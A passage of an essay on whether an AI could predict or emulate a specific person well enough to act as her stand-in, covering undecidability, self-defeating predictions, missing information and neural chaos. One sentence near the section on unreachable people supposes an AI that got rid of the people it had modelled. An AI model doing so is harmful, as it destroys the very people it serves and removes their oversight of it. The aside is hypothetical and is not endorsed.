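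A distributional match, however, is a middle position, because it only has to behave like Anna on one of the many Tuesdays she might have had. It must have her habits, which makes it much more specific than "a human", but it is much easier than predicting the minute of landfall. Simon interprets Landgrebe and Smith's "adequate" model as one whose predictions are accurate enough for the task, so the argument has to be made again for each task. It looks weak for routine complaints and rather stronger for decades of reflection.

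Their argument about digital twins holds up best. A model fitted to someone's past behaviour is reliable only if the future resembles the past, and in a complex system the patterns shift. If Anna nearly goes bankrupt this winter, a twin built from her generous summer emails will give away money that she no longer would. Somebody can fix this by collecting new emails, but they will have to keep doing so for as long as the twin is in use.

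### Undecidable questions

Some questions about programs provably have no general method of solution. The best known is the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing's 1936 work led to the following argument that no program can always answer this correctly.

Suppose a program H could determine whether any program would stop on any given input. Then we could write another program, D, which takes the text of a program P and runs H to check whether P would stop if given its own text as input. D runs forever if H outputs yes, and stops if H outputs no. If we run D on its own text, H's output is about D itself, and D does the opposite of what H predicted. H is wrong either way, so H can't exist.

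Rice's theorem extends this to almost anything we might want to know about a program's behaviour. If a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it while others don't, no program can decide in every case whether a given program has it. Suppose we had a perfect test for whether a program ever approves a refund. For any program P, we could write a new program that silently runs P to the end and then approves a refund. The new program approves a refund exactly when P stops, so our test would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

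An emulation of Anna is a program, and whether she will approve a refund is a question about that program's behaviour. The theorems rule out only a single method that answers such questions for *every* program, so an AI could still have a method that works for Anna, just as engineers can know what a particular calculator will do.

A deadline removes the problem. Suppose the AI must predict whether Anna will approve the refund by the end of an eight-hour day, and the emulation updates its state 1,000 times a second. The AI runs it for 28.8 million updates and looks at the result. That could take a lot of computation, but it is certain to finish.

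(A finite memory also makes the halting problem solvable in principle, because a machine with n bits has at most 2ⁿ states and must eventually stop or repeat itself. This is no practical help. With only 300 bits, there are already more states than atoms in the observable universe.)

An AI might have to run Anna to find out what she does, because nobody wrote her, let alone wrote her to be easy to analyse. Programmers sometimes dismiss these theorems by saying that good programmers write only programs they can understand, which is a reasonable reply about software but doesn't apply to a person.

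Undecidability becomes a concern when there is no deadline. In Leake's QACI, the chain of imagined Annas continues until one of them gives the agreed phrase. Asking whether one ever will is a form of halting question. No general method is guaranteed to settle it, although the theorem doesn't rule out predicting this particular chain. If the chain never ends, running it for longer will never reveal that. A limit of, say, 36,500 links would make the question answerable, but the chain would sometimes stop before Anna gave an answer.

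### Processes with no shortcut

A formula can give the balance after a century of compound interest without calculating each year in turn. Some processes seem to have no such formula, so learning what happens after a million steps takes about a million steps of work. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software designer, called this computational irreducibility.

If Anna's thinking is irreducible, an AI can still find out what she would say, but only by emulating her. It would lose the shortcut Christiano hoped for, in which the AI reasons about her conclusions without emulating her. It would also need a separate run for each question, so learning how she would react to a million proposals might take a million runs.

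The AI could still finish before Anna does, because irreducibility limits how many steps it can skip but not how fast it can take them. A machine that ran Anna at 1,000 times her speed would get through her working day in about 29 seconds and a hundred years of deliberation in about five weeks. So for most jobs, irreducibility would make this an argument about computing power.

A process can also be irreducible in general and easy to predict in the cases that matter. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid live or die according to a simple rule about their neighbours, and no general shortcut predicts what a pattern will do. But one small pattern, the glider, reappears every four steps one square further along a diagonal. If nothing is in its way, anyone can work out that after four million steps it will be a million squares further along.

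Some of Anna's behavior can probably be predicted without simulating every step of her thinking. A description that fits on an index card may be enough to predict how she would respond to a customer who is polite about finding a hair in the soup. Predicting what she would conclude about ethics after thirty years could require the full simulation. Nobody has proved that human thought is irreducible, but nobody has found a shortcut for the difficult parts of it either.

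### When the person learns the prediction

Suppose that Anna can either refund a bill or refuse, and that an AI tells her its prediction first. She is in a bad mood and wants to prove it wrong. If p is the prediction and a(p) is what she does after hearing it, then

a(refund) = refuse,  a(refuse) = refund.

A correct prediction would need a(p) = p, and neither option satisfies that, so the AI could know everything about her and still be unable to announce a correct prediction.

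If the computer seals its written prediction in an envelope, the problem disappears, because Anna can't react to a prediction she hasn't read. Her choice no longer depends on p. If she would refund the bill whatever the envelope contains, then "refund" is correct. Sealing the envelope doesn't make her brain any easier to predict.

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that people can sometimes defy a prediction even when it is kept secret from them. If Anna knows what data the AI has, and can work out what they imply before she has to choose, she can calculate the prediction and defy it. Scriven accepts that a secret prediction is still a prediction, but says that in this case the data imply either a false one or none at all.

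This requires Anna to meet Scriven's condition, which is that she must value surprising the predictor more than the largest difference in value between her options. If refusing would save her ten euros, she will defy a prediction of "refuse" only if proving the AI wrong is worth more than ten euros to her. Many people would sometimes meet this condition.

Scriven proposes an experiment to show that people can be this contrary. Someone announces a guess about whether he will turn his head left or right, and he turns the other way. Each guess has an even chance of being the one that an omniscient psychologist would have announced. After ten rounds, he has defied every guess, and the chance that none of them matched the psychologist's is 1 in 1,024.

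In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), the philosopher David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson found a hidden premise in Scriven's argument about secret predictions, which is that Anna and the AI can both finish their calculations. To defy an unannounced prediction, Anna must finish reproducing the AI's calculation. To make the prediction, the AI must finish modelling Anna, including her attempt to reproduce its calculation. For any given Anna there may be an AI with enough computing power to predict her, and for any given AI there may be an Anna with enough to escape it, but it doesn't follow that each can have enough against the other.

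If only the AI finishes calculating, Anna doesn't know what to defy, and the prediction is correct. If the AI can't finish, it has to guess. Lewis and Richardson also consider an Anna who can put off her choice for as long as she needs to calculate. But if she can have unlimited time, so can the AI, and then both might calculate forever. Lewis and Richardson don't accept that this is possible, even in principle.

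I think Lewis and Richardson win this exchange.

Anna, working by hand while customers wait, will not reproduce a superintelligence's calculation before she replies. She could ask a second superintelligence to do it for her, but the argument would then be about a contest between two AIs rather than human unpredictability.

Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proved a more general limit on any device that predicts, observes or remembers the world it is part of. In each complete possible history of the universe, u, the device has a set-up, X(u), and a yes-or-no conclusion, Y(u), which is +1 for yes and −1 for no. The device infers a fact if, for every yes-or-no question about the fact's value, there is a set-up for which the conclusion is correct in every history with that set-up.

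For any device, there is a fact that it can't infer. Take Γ(u) = −Y(u), the opposite of whatever the device concludes, and ask whether Γ is +1. A correct conclusion would require

Y(u) = −Y(u),

which is false for both +1 and −1. In ordinary language, the question is "Will you answer no to this?", and both answers are wrong. The result holds in a clockwork universe without chaos or quantum uncertainty, and for a computer of unlimited power. It holds even if someone writes the correct answer into the device's program beforehand.

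Wolpert also proved that two devices can't infer each other if each can be set up independently of the other. So two superintelligences of this kind couldn't both be infallible about each other's conclusions. But he showed that for any single fact, some possible device can infer it, and he notes that the limits are often irrelevant because people usually care about particular questions. The limits prevent the AI from reliably predicting whether Anna will refund a particular bill only if her decision is tied to its answer in the wrong way, as when she hears the prediction and does the opposite.

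Most stand-ins can avoid that difficulty. If a model approves a payment on Anna's behalf, its decision should match what she would have said if someone had asked her and there had been no model. Her later reaction to the decision doesn't change what she would have said. The difficulty arises when the real people still have a decision to make and learn what their model has decided.

Suppose seven philosophers must vote on whether an AI may carry out a plan. Without hearing a prediction, they would approve it by four votes to three. But one of the four dislikes being on the winning side and will switch if she hears that her side is going to win. If the AI announces that its model predicts approval, she switches and the group refuses by four to three. If it announces that the model predicts refusal, she doesn't switch and the group approves. Either announcement is wrong, even if the model perfectly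 predicts how the group would have voted without one.

Larger groups can be easier. The economist Herbert Simon showed that a pollster can sometimes publish a forecast that allows for its own effect. Suppose that 60% of voters would support a candidate if the forecast were 50%, and that every point above 50 in the forecast costs the candidate half a point. The vote v then depends on the forecast p as

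v = 60 − 0.5(p − 50).

Publishing a forecast of about 56.7% moves the vote to that figure. Scriven objected that voters may not react so smoothly. If 12% of the electorate abandons the candidate as soon as the forecast goes above 50%, the candidate gets 48% after any forecast above 50% and 60% after any other, so no published forecast can be right. In a group of seven, one person changing their mind makes the result jump by about 14 points.

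An AI that shapes people's lives for years has a related problem, even if it never announces its predictions. People's opinions of the AI will depend on what it does, so to predict those opinions it has to predict its own actions. Wolpert's theorem rules out doing this infallibly, but it doesn't rule out an AI that is right about nearly everything anyone asks.

A trusting Anna may be more of a problem than a contrary one. Suppose she assumes that the model knows her better than she knows herself, and does whatever it announces:

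a(refund) = refund,  a(refuse) = refuse.

Now both predictions are correct. The model will have a perfect record, and it would have the same record if it tossed a coin.

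## The case that the missing ingredient is information

Even if brains are computable and a superintelligence has all the computing power it wants, it can't emulate Anna until it has enough information to distinguish her from all the other people she might be. Intelligence helps it draw conclusions from the facts it has, but doesn't supply facts that nobody recorded. *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, in the newsletter Understanding AI, argues that simulations in general need a lot of real-world data to be accurate. For brain emulation, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) identifies experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms, as the main barrier to better models.

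Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may learn to write in the diarist's style and repeat the diarist's opinions. If someone asks it about a childhood memory that the diarist never wrote down, it will most likely make up a plausible one. A true emulation would recall the memory, or report that it had none.

The model here lacked information about a memory and made one up. A better model would indicate that the information was missing instead of making up a memory, but it would be no closer to producing the real one.

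Zanichelli and colleagues credit the underlying point to a blog post, Sandberg's *How many persons can there be* (2012). Sandberg asked whether anyone could rebuild a person from stored email, life recordings, personality quizzes and a genome. He assumed unlimited computing power, with only the information limited, and concluded that the reconstruction still looked infeasible.

### The data processing inequality

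Let X be Anna's mind, Y a record she has left, and Z anything that somebody computes from the record, such as a summary, a digital twin or a superintelligence's best guess. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the amount by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. Its unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

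I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

This is the data processing inequality. Nothing computed from the record alone can carry more information about Anna than the record does.

Suppose Anna's diary begins when she is twenty, and its only sentence about boats is "Skipped the lake trip again." In one possible history, she nearly drowned when she was seven and never told anyone. In another, she gets seasick. She writes the same diary in both. A program given the diary therefore gets the same input in both cases, so it must produce the same output, or the same distribution of outputs if it uses random numbers. If it concludes that she nearly drowned, it will be wrong about the Anna who gets seasick.

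Knowing about people in general helps the program guess. If four out of five people who write such a sentence are seasick, it should guess seasickness, and it will be right 80% of the time. But it will make the same guess about everyone who left this diary, so it will be wrong about every Anna who nearly drowned. The fact that would distinguish these cases is missing because, as *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) describes, information is destroyed when different messages converge to the same message.

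*Randomness Conservation Inequalities* (Levin, 1984) proves a version for individual objects, which doesn't need a probability distribution over possible Annas. It shows that no program can increase the information that a string of data contains about something else, except by a small constant or an occasional lucky guess. Levin compares the attempt to torturing a witness who knows nothing about the crime.

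### Thirty-three bits and 2.5 petabytes

Working out who wrote the diary takes very little information. Each bit halves the number of candidates, and 2³³ is slightly more than eight billion, so about 33 bits are enough to single out one person on Earth. EFF, a digital-rights group, calculates that a birthday provides 8.5 bits and gender provides one. Living in a particular postal district of Louisville, Kentucky, with 452 residents, provided 23.8 bits when the world had 6.6 billion people. Together these facts give 33.3 bits, which is probably enough to identify the person.

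Describing a brain takes far more information. Sandberg assumes 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses, and finds that a list of which neurons connect to which would need about 23 petabits (23 × 10¹⁵ bits). Many different wirings would amount to the same person, so he supposes that a tenth of anyone's connections could change without making a noticeable difference. Even this generous allowance lowers the figure only to about 20 petabits, or 2.5 petabytes. Storage estimates in the 2008 roadmap start at about 0.6 petabytes. *How Complex Are Individual Differences?*, an essay fairly hopeful about rebuilding people from records, takes 8 petabytes from the same roadmap as the most likely figure. Even the lowest of these estimates is about 150 trillion times the information needed to identify someone.

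The two counts are so different because they refer to choices from different lists. Thirty-three bits pick out one person from a list of people who already exist, so they don't need to describe that person. Similarly, Anna's phone number is enough to reach her and nobody else, but it doesn't contain anything she will say when she picks up. To specify her brain without access to it, the modeller has to pick it out from all the brains that could have existed. Sandberg's figures imply about 10 to the power of 6 × 10¹⁵ distinguishable ones.

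(By coincidence, a personality test can also yield 33 bits. Five traits, each measured to the nearest 1%, give 10¹⁰ possible profiles. That would be enough to give everyone alive a different one, but two people with the same profile could still speak different languages and vote for different parties.)

Sandberg also estimates how long it would take to collect the 20 petabits by watching someone. If Anna revealed 10,000 useful bits a second through everything she did or didn't do, it would take 63,377 years. Her writing would reveal information much more slowly. Someone who typed 100 words a minute for every waking moment of their life would produce about 22.4 gigabytes of text, less than a 300,000th of the 8 petabytes.

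### Getting further with the same person

The task is less hopeless than these figures suggest, because Sandberg's count treats any neuron as equally free to connect to any other. Real brains are much more alike than that. A modeller who already had one good human brain model, and knew Anna's language and culture, would need only information about how she differs. *How Complex Are Individual Differences?* argues that these differences could be modest, and cites psychologist Thomas Landauer's 1986 estimate, based on memory tests, that people retain about a billion bits over a lifetime. That is 125 megabytes, or one 20-millionth of Sandberg's figure. English text carries roughly one bit per character, so Anna could in principle type out a billion bits in about fifteen years of full-time work.

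Sandberg objected that Landauer's estimate seems to count what people consciously learn, and not the information embodied in who they are. Anna may be able to list every regular customer, but she probably can't write down how she tells that one of them is lying. A stand-in that answers complaints would need that skill more than the list. Nobody knows how many bits the skill takes up, so the true requirement could be anywhere between the two estimates.

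A superintelligence would also learn more from the diary than we could. The data processing inequality applies to the information a record contains, which may be more than a given reader can extract. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out that the standard theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. They define a measure of the structure that a limited observer can learn from data, and argue that it typically grows with the observer's computing budget. One of their examples is AlphaZero, a program that learned superhuman chess from only the rules and games against itself. The hash of Anna's brain data is a more extreme case, since nobody can use the information in it.

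AlphaZero's success doesn't carry over to the lake example. Enough computation will find good chess moves because the rules determine which moves are good, but the diary doesn't determine whether Anna nearly drowned. A superintelligence might notice a clue that human readers had missed, such as that she also avoids swimming pools. But if the two histories would produce exactly the same diary, it contains no evidence of which one happened.

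The simplest way to get the missing information is to ask Anna. The inequality covers only what somebody computes from Y alone, and her answer to a new question is a new record. Her answer to "Can you swim?" might do more to separate the two histories than a thousand more pages about the café. Intelligence helps most with missing data here, because a superintelligence could work out where its remaining models of Anna disagree and ask her about those points. It would still be limited by how fast she can answer and how well she knows herself. Sandberg thought that collecting enough data to specify a brain within a lifetime would require tens of megabits a second, and therefore a direct connection to the nervous system.

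Finally, most of Anna's mind may not matter for the job. If a stand-in only has to answer complaints about soup, one stand-in can serve for both Annas, because they would write the same replies. The record only needs to settle the facts about X that change the answers. *How Complex Are Individual Differences?* makes the related point that forgotten events should have observable effects if they still matter. That seems right for Anna's dislike of boats. It is less reassuring for decisions unlike any she has faced, since a difference can have no visible effect for forty years and then determine what she does when a customer's child falls into the lake.

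I think this last reply and the chance to ask questions together make missing data a minor problem for narrow tasks when the people being emulated are alive. They help much less with emulating years of deliberation about values, where nobody can say in advance which facts about a person will matter.

### People who are dead or out of reach

After Anna dies, nobody can ask her anything else, and the only sources left are her papers, other people's memories of her, and her body. A flake of her skin contains her genome, which Sandberg estimates differs from a standard human genome by about 20 megabytes. But genes don't specify most of the brain's wiring. If someone preserved her brain, it may still hold much more of the information, though a scanner might recover only some of it.

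Some people who hope for a cheaper route to immortality have proposed reconstructing a person without preserving the brain. *Is cryonics necessary?* suggests starting with what all humans share, then adding the traits the person shares with similar people and the memories they wrote down. Another proposal, in *If we’re relying on a future superintelligence to reconstruct our brains*, is to record a few decades of video and store the hard drives in vaults until an AI finds them. The same discussion quotes the objection that a brain has at least 10¹⁴ synaptic strengths, while a lifetime of recording comes to less than 2 × 10¹⁴ bits. That is fewer than two bits per synapse, and the AI would also have to work out which neurons each synapse connects. Much of the video would also show what was in front of Anna rather than what she thought of it.

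The record is even thinner for people who died long ago. In *neuroimaging as alternativesupplement to cryonics*, an online discussion, one participant asks how much more faithful a reconstructed Tutankhamen would be than a talented, well-informed actor. Another replies that the reconstruction could have the correct leg injured and food preferences that fit the wear on his teeth. Those details would make the reconstruction more faithful, but they wouldn't help it give the advice Tutankhamen would have given.

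A sceptic in that discussion compares the project to deleting 9,999 of every 10,000 bits from the output of a random 100-state Turing machine, a very simple kind of computer, and expecting a sufficiently advanced mind to recover them. The comparison favours the optimists more than it seems to, because about 1,700 bits are enough to describe a two-symbol machine of that size. With unlimited computing power and a long enough output, someone might identify the machine from the surviving bits and run it to regenerate the rest. Missing data is recoverable when its source can be described briefly. But Tutankhamen was the product of a genome, a semi-random process of brain development and about eighteen years of experience, and most of that left no trace.

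Others would rerun history in a simulation and keep only the versions consistent with every surviving document. This uses the evidence well, but it can't choose between the two versions of Anna, because both are consistent with her diary. Sandberg suggests that an arbitrarily powerful civilisation might find it simpler to simulate all possible past humans, which would include the real Anna. That might console her family, but it wouldn't show what she would have decided, because the simulation would also include an Anna for every other possible decision.

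Some living people are out of reach too. They may refuse to answer questions, or the AI may have no way to contact them. Similarly, an AI that got rid of the people it had modelled could never again check a doubtful prediction against them, so its models would already have to be good enough.

### Too little data or too weak a model?

When a digital twin gets someone wrong, the missing fact may not have been in the record, or the model may have failed to use it. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, separate the two:

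prediction error = irreducible error + learning error.

Irreducible error is the variation in outcomes among people whose records are identical, and learning error is all other prediction error. No algorithm can reduce irreducible error unless the task changes, such as when new data is added.

Lundberg and colleagues studied an earlier competition in which hundreds of researchers tried to predict children's school grades at age 15 from 12,942 survey responses collected between birth and age nine. The best entry scored 0.19 on a scale where 0 means guessing the average for everyone and 1 means perfect prediction. They interviewed 40 of the families. A boy they call Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 and an actual one of 1.75. That term he had been attending online school from the basement, where he often played video games. When his mother found out, she made him work upstairs again,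 and his grades recovered.

No algorithm could have predicted from data that stopped when Charles was nine that he would be in the basement. But a stand-in for Charles wouldn't have to predict that. Somebody would tell the stand-in that Charles was in the basement with a games console and ask what he would do next. Failures to forecast people's lives therefore make the shortage of data for stand-ins look worse than it is, since some of the missing information is about future events rather than the person.

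With thousands of survey responses each, hardly any two people have identical records, so nobody can measure irreducible error just by comparing them. Catt (2026), in *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction*, gives a formula that shows the difficulty. Suppose a model assigns probabilities q to Anna's possible answers, and its penalty is −log q for the answer she actually gives. Let p* be the true probabilities given the record. Then

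expected penalty = H(answer | record) + E[D(p*‖q)].

The first term is the uncertainty that would remain for a perfect reader of the record. The second measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. An experimenter can estimate the total but can't split it into the two terms without knowing p*.

The obvious test is to add data and see whether predictions improve. An improvement would show that the earlier record was missing something useful, but a lack of improvement is inconclusive because the model may be failing to use the new data. *Decoding the Human Factor* (2026) compared a model fine-tuned to predict behaviour with ordinary language models given descriptions of people in their prompts. Going from 5 to 20 personality traits per person improved the fine-tuned model's predictions but made little difference to the others. Someone who tested only the prompted models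 might have concluded that the extra traits contained no useful information.

A convincing result can also be misleading. Some systems reconstruct the picture a person is looking at from recordings of their brain. *BrainBits* (2024) limited how much information from the recordings these systems could use, and found that they needed surprisingly little to reach their full performance. Much of the quality can come from what a system has already learned about pictures. The same test would work for digital twins. If a twin sounded just as much like Anna after losing nine-tenths of her diary, it was getting little from those pages.

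Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, warn that nobody can know whether all reducible error has been removed, so an outcome is only unpredictable relative to particular data. They recommend varying the data and seeing which errors shrink. To apply this to a twin, an experimenter could remove every mention of certain facts from Anna's record and ask increasingly capable models to infer them. If the stronger models do better, the record contained information that the weaker ones could not use. If they all do no better than guesses based on people like Anna, and restoring a single sentence lets even the weakest model answer correctly, the problem was missing information.

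## Do chaos and quantum noise rule out a faithful copy?

Suppose a superintelligence has scanned Anna's brain and has every record it could want. Its measurements will still be slightly wrong and her brain is noisy, so the copy and the original will soon be in different states. Chaos can amplify tiny differences, and quantum mechanics may stop anyone from measuring precisely enough to prevent this. Yudkowsky thinks the brain is almost certainly chaotic and that this rules out a perfect simulation. He thinks the remaining question is which imperfect results are acceptable.

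### How long a prediction lasts

In a chaotic system, two nearly identical starting states move apart exponentially. If a model of Anna's brain starts with an error δ, the error after t seconds is roughly δe^(λt). Here λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which nearby states separate. The prediction fails when the error reaches Δ, the largest error the job can tolerate. Setting δe^(λt) equal to Δ and solving for t gives

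t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

Because of the logarithm, large improvements in measurement extend the prediction only slightly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that errors grow tenfold every 100 milliseconds, which makes λ about 23 per second. If the scan is accurate to one part in a million and the job allows errors of up to one part in ten, the prediction lasts half a second. Ten more decimal digits of accuracy would add one second. Following Anna through an eight-hour day would take about 288,000 more digits.

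The formula assumes steady growth, which may not hold in a brain. Engelken, Monteforte and Wolf (2024), in *Sparse chaos in cortical circuits*, calculated Lyapunov exponents for model networks of neurons that signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A neuron is most sensitive to disturbance during the upswing that leads to a spike. If the upswing is very short, few incoming spikes arrive during it, and the network stays nearly stable for long periods between short bursts of intense chaos. Real cortical neurons appear to have upswings this short. A prediction might therefore stay accurate for much longer than the average growth rate suggests, or fail almost at once.

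The formula also assumes that all the error is in the starting state. But brains keep adding more error, for instance when a synapse fails to pass on a spike, so even a perfect scan would not let anyone predict Anna's spikes indefinitely.

### One extra spike

In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, London, Roth and colleagues (2010) measured how much living cortex amplifies small disturbances. They recorded from single neurons in the barrel cortex of rats, which processes touch from the whiskers, and found that one extra spike in one neuron produces about 28 additional spikes among the neurons it connects to and detectably raises the firing rate of the local network. From this they calculated that a neuron's voltage must vary by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts for reasons unrelated to any stimulus. Since this variation carries no information, they concluded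 that cortex probably relies mainly on how often neurons fire, and much less on exactly when they fire. If so, a copy of Anna could get the timing of nearly every spike wrong and still work.

The extra spikes can't keep multiplying. If each of the 28 produced 28 more, there would be almost 22,000 after three rounds, and every stray spike might set off a seizure. *Reservoirs of Stability* (2011) shows one way a network can avoid this. When the researchers deleted a single spike from a model network, the rest of the network made up for it almost immediately with one extra spike, so the total hardly changed. But the pattern of which neurons fired, and when, still diverged exponentially from the undisturbed run.

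Nobody can return a living rat's brain to an earlier state and run it again, so animal experiments show only the first steps of this divergence. In *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019) ran this experiment on a detailed simulation of a piece of rat cortex with 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses. They saved the simulation's complete state and resumed from it twice, with different random numbers for the noise. Within 20 milliseconds, the difference between the neurons' voltages in the two runs was more than half the difference between unrelated runs. After about 400 milliseconds, the two runs were no longer statistically distinguishable from unrelated runs.

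They then made the noise identical in both runs and gave one neuron an extra spike in one of them. The runs diverged more slowly, but the difference eventually became similarly large. A current so weak that it moved most spikes by less than 0.05 milliseconds had the same eventual effect.

*Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* describes a much larger but less detailed model, which represents one hemisphere of human cortex with 3.5 million neurons. Adding one spike in the visual cortex changed the spiking in all 34 modelled areas in under 50 milliseconds. But the test counted any spike that appeared or disappeared within a tenth of a millisecond, so the activity in those areas may not have been noticeably different.

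In the newest test in living animals, Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues (2026, *Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex*) used light to add a few spikes to single neurons in the visual cortex of awake mice, and filmed the activity of hundreds of neighbours. About 15% of the neighbours fired more, and fewer than 1% fired less. A program using only the neighbours' activity correctly identified the stimulated neuron about 60% of the time, compared with 10–25% for guessing. That information vanished almost as soon as the stimulation stopped, and the overall variability of the network did not change. The disturbance itself may still have persisted, because a chaotic network would carry it in a different direction on each trial, and a program that looks for a consistent pattern would then find nothing.

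Other experiments disagree about the size and even the direction of the effect. According to *The logic of recurrent circuits in the primary visual cortex*, comparable studies in mice mostly found that stimulation suppresses the surrounding network, and the effects of stimulating one neuron are very small. Sadeh and Clopath (2020), in *Theory of neuronal perturbome in cortical networks*, used computer models to show how one neuron's influence depends on the pattern of connections, which may explain some of the contradictions. The direction hardly matters for chaos, since a missing spike makes two runs differ just as an extra one does.

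Neurons can respond very reliably to sensory input, which is stronger evidence that the brain is not hopelessly noisy. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, recorded neurons in mice as the animals felt objects with their whiskers, and found that the responses to touch often varied as little as is theoretically possible. In Nolte and colleagues' simulation, sensory input also made some neurons fire with almost perfect reliability, although the network remained chaotic. Amplification can also be orderly. *Single spikes drive sequential propagation and routing of activity* cites evidence that a single spike can trigger a reliable sequence of further spikes in human and turtle cortex.

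So a copy of Anna that sees and hears the same customers she does may stay closer to her than one that sits alone and thinks. This is an inference from small patches of cortex, but if it is right, it is a problem for proposals that rely on copies deliberating alone for years.

Customers will notice a difference in spikes only if it changes what Anna says or does. Sometimes very few neurons are enough to change behaviour. *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?* reports that mice can detect when only about 14 cortical neurons are activated. *A network model of the barrel cortex combined with a differentiator detector* cites earlier work showing that stimulating a single neuron in the motor cortex can move a whisker. These experiments were designed to detect small effects, and nobody has measured how often a stray spike changes an ordinary decision.

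### Quantum states that nobody can copy

In a 1951 radio talk, Turing said that a suitably programmed computer would behave like a brain only if calculation could in principle predict what brains do. He mentioned the physicist Arthur Eddington's view that quantum indeterminacy makes such prediction impossible. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (Aaronson, 2013) returns to the question, starting from the no-cloning theorem, under which no physical procedure can take a system in an unknown quantum state and produce two systems in that state.

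The proof is short. The simplest quantum system, a qubit, has a state α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. A measurement gives 0 or 1, with probabilities that depend on the numbers α and β. Suppose a machine could copy both |0⟩ and |1⟩ correctly, turning them into |00⟩ and |11⟩. Quantum mechanics is linear, so what the machine does to a combination follows from what it does to the parts. Given the qubit, it must produce

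α|00⟩ + β|11⟩.

Two copies of the qubit would instead be

α²|00⟩ + αβ|01⟩ + αβ|10⟩ + β²|11⟩.

These are the same only if α or β is zero, when the qubit was simply 0 or 1 all along. Measuring the qubit first doesn't help, because the measurement yields a single bit and destroys the rest of the information. (Someone who already knows how to prepare the state can prepare it again, which is why the theorem applies only to unknown states.)

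The theorem applies to the café's till as much as to Anna, yet people copy the till's records every day. This works because the records consist of robust features, such as which switches are on, that a machine can read without disturbing. The theorem is an obstacle to copying Anna only if something important about her depends on delicate quantum states.

There is good reason to doubt that thought depends on quantum superpositions, in which a system is in a combination of several states. Contact with the surroundings quickly destroys superpositions, a process called decoherence. In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, Tegmark (1999) calculated that this takes between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹³ seconds in the brain, while the processes relevant to thought take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second. Even the longest-lived superpositions would last only about one ten-billionth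 as long as the fastest of those processes.

Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules*, defended Penrose and Hameroff's idea that quantum computation happens in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. Using different assumptions from Tegmark's, they calculated that quantum coherence there could last 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, and perhaps as long as a tenth of a second if the surrounding material provides shielding. But they accepted Tegmark's result for whole neurons, as *Quantum Models of Mind* points out. *Nontrivial quantum effects in biology*, a 2007 review by physicists, describes large-scale quantum coherence in anything as warm and wet as a brain as very implausible.

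Decoherence makes it much more likely that a scanner could read the features a copy needs, such as the strengths of synapses. But it doesn't refute Aaronson, because his argument requires only a brief quantum event at the right place, not a brain that is a quantum computer. A photon might slightly disturb a few molecules near an ion channel, one of the tiny gates that control whether a neuron fires. The channel could then open and make the neuron fire, and chaos could amplify the effect. The photon's quantum state would have to survive only until the photon hit something.

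Aaronson is interested in "Knightian" uncertainty, where nobody can assign reliable probabilities. Ordinary quantum randomness wouldn't be enough for his purpose. Nobody can predict when a radioactive atom will decay, but physicists know the probabilities, and a copy of Anna could use a random-number generator that matches them. Even the weather is arguably too predictable, because forecasters can give well-calibrated odds of rain.

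He suggests that such uncertainty might come from "freebits", which are qubits whose state nobody could learn, even as a set of probabilities, because it goes back to the beginning of the universe without passing through anything a predictor could have measured. A photon from a laser doesn't qualify, because the predictor could measure the laser, and neither does an ordinary bit, because the predictor could read it without disturbing it. If freebits exist and sometimes affect people's decisions, no technology could predict those decisions, even probabilistically.

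Freebits might come from radiation left over from the early universe, but Aaronson raises two problems with this idea. The radiation was emitted about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, so how a freebit got through the hot period before that would still need explaining. And a person deep in a mine, shielded from the radiation, would presumably become predictable until they came back up. He also says nobody knows how long a brain takes to amplify the effect of a single photon, or whether the photon would leave other traces that the predictor could measure.

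Aaronson is sceptical of the picture. He claims only that it is coherent and that evidence could refute it, for example by showing that brains are as predictable as computers equipped with random-number generators. But if it is true, it is a more serious threat to stand-ins than chaos is, because some of Anna's decisions would have no probabilities for a copy to match. There is currently no evidence that freebits exist or that they influence decisions about refunds.

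### Restarting Anna

Suppose someone could return the real Anna to her state at eight this morning and let the day run again with slightly different noise. If Nolte and colleagues' simulation is any guide, her neurons would spike differently within a fraction of a second. By lunchtime she might have used different words with a customer, or refused a refund she had granted the first time. She would still be Anna, so a copy that differs from her no more than this second run does should count as faithful. The real Anna would also fail a test that required an exact match.

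The model that refunds at random with Anna's own 70% probability matches her decision only 58% of the time. But two restarts of the real Anna agree no more often than that once noise has erased the effect of their shared starting point. So chaos rules out an exact match in the long run, but it doesn't prevent a copy from matching the distribution of her decisions.

That is because much of what makes Anna recognisable, such as her memories, habits and opinions of her suppliers, changes far more slowly than her spikes do. Similarly, Engelken and colleagues found that large changes in the amount of chaos in their networks left the statistics of the spikes almost unchanged. Spike statistics are very different from decisions about refunds, but the result shows that a network's typical behaviour can be stable even when its exact behaviour isn't.

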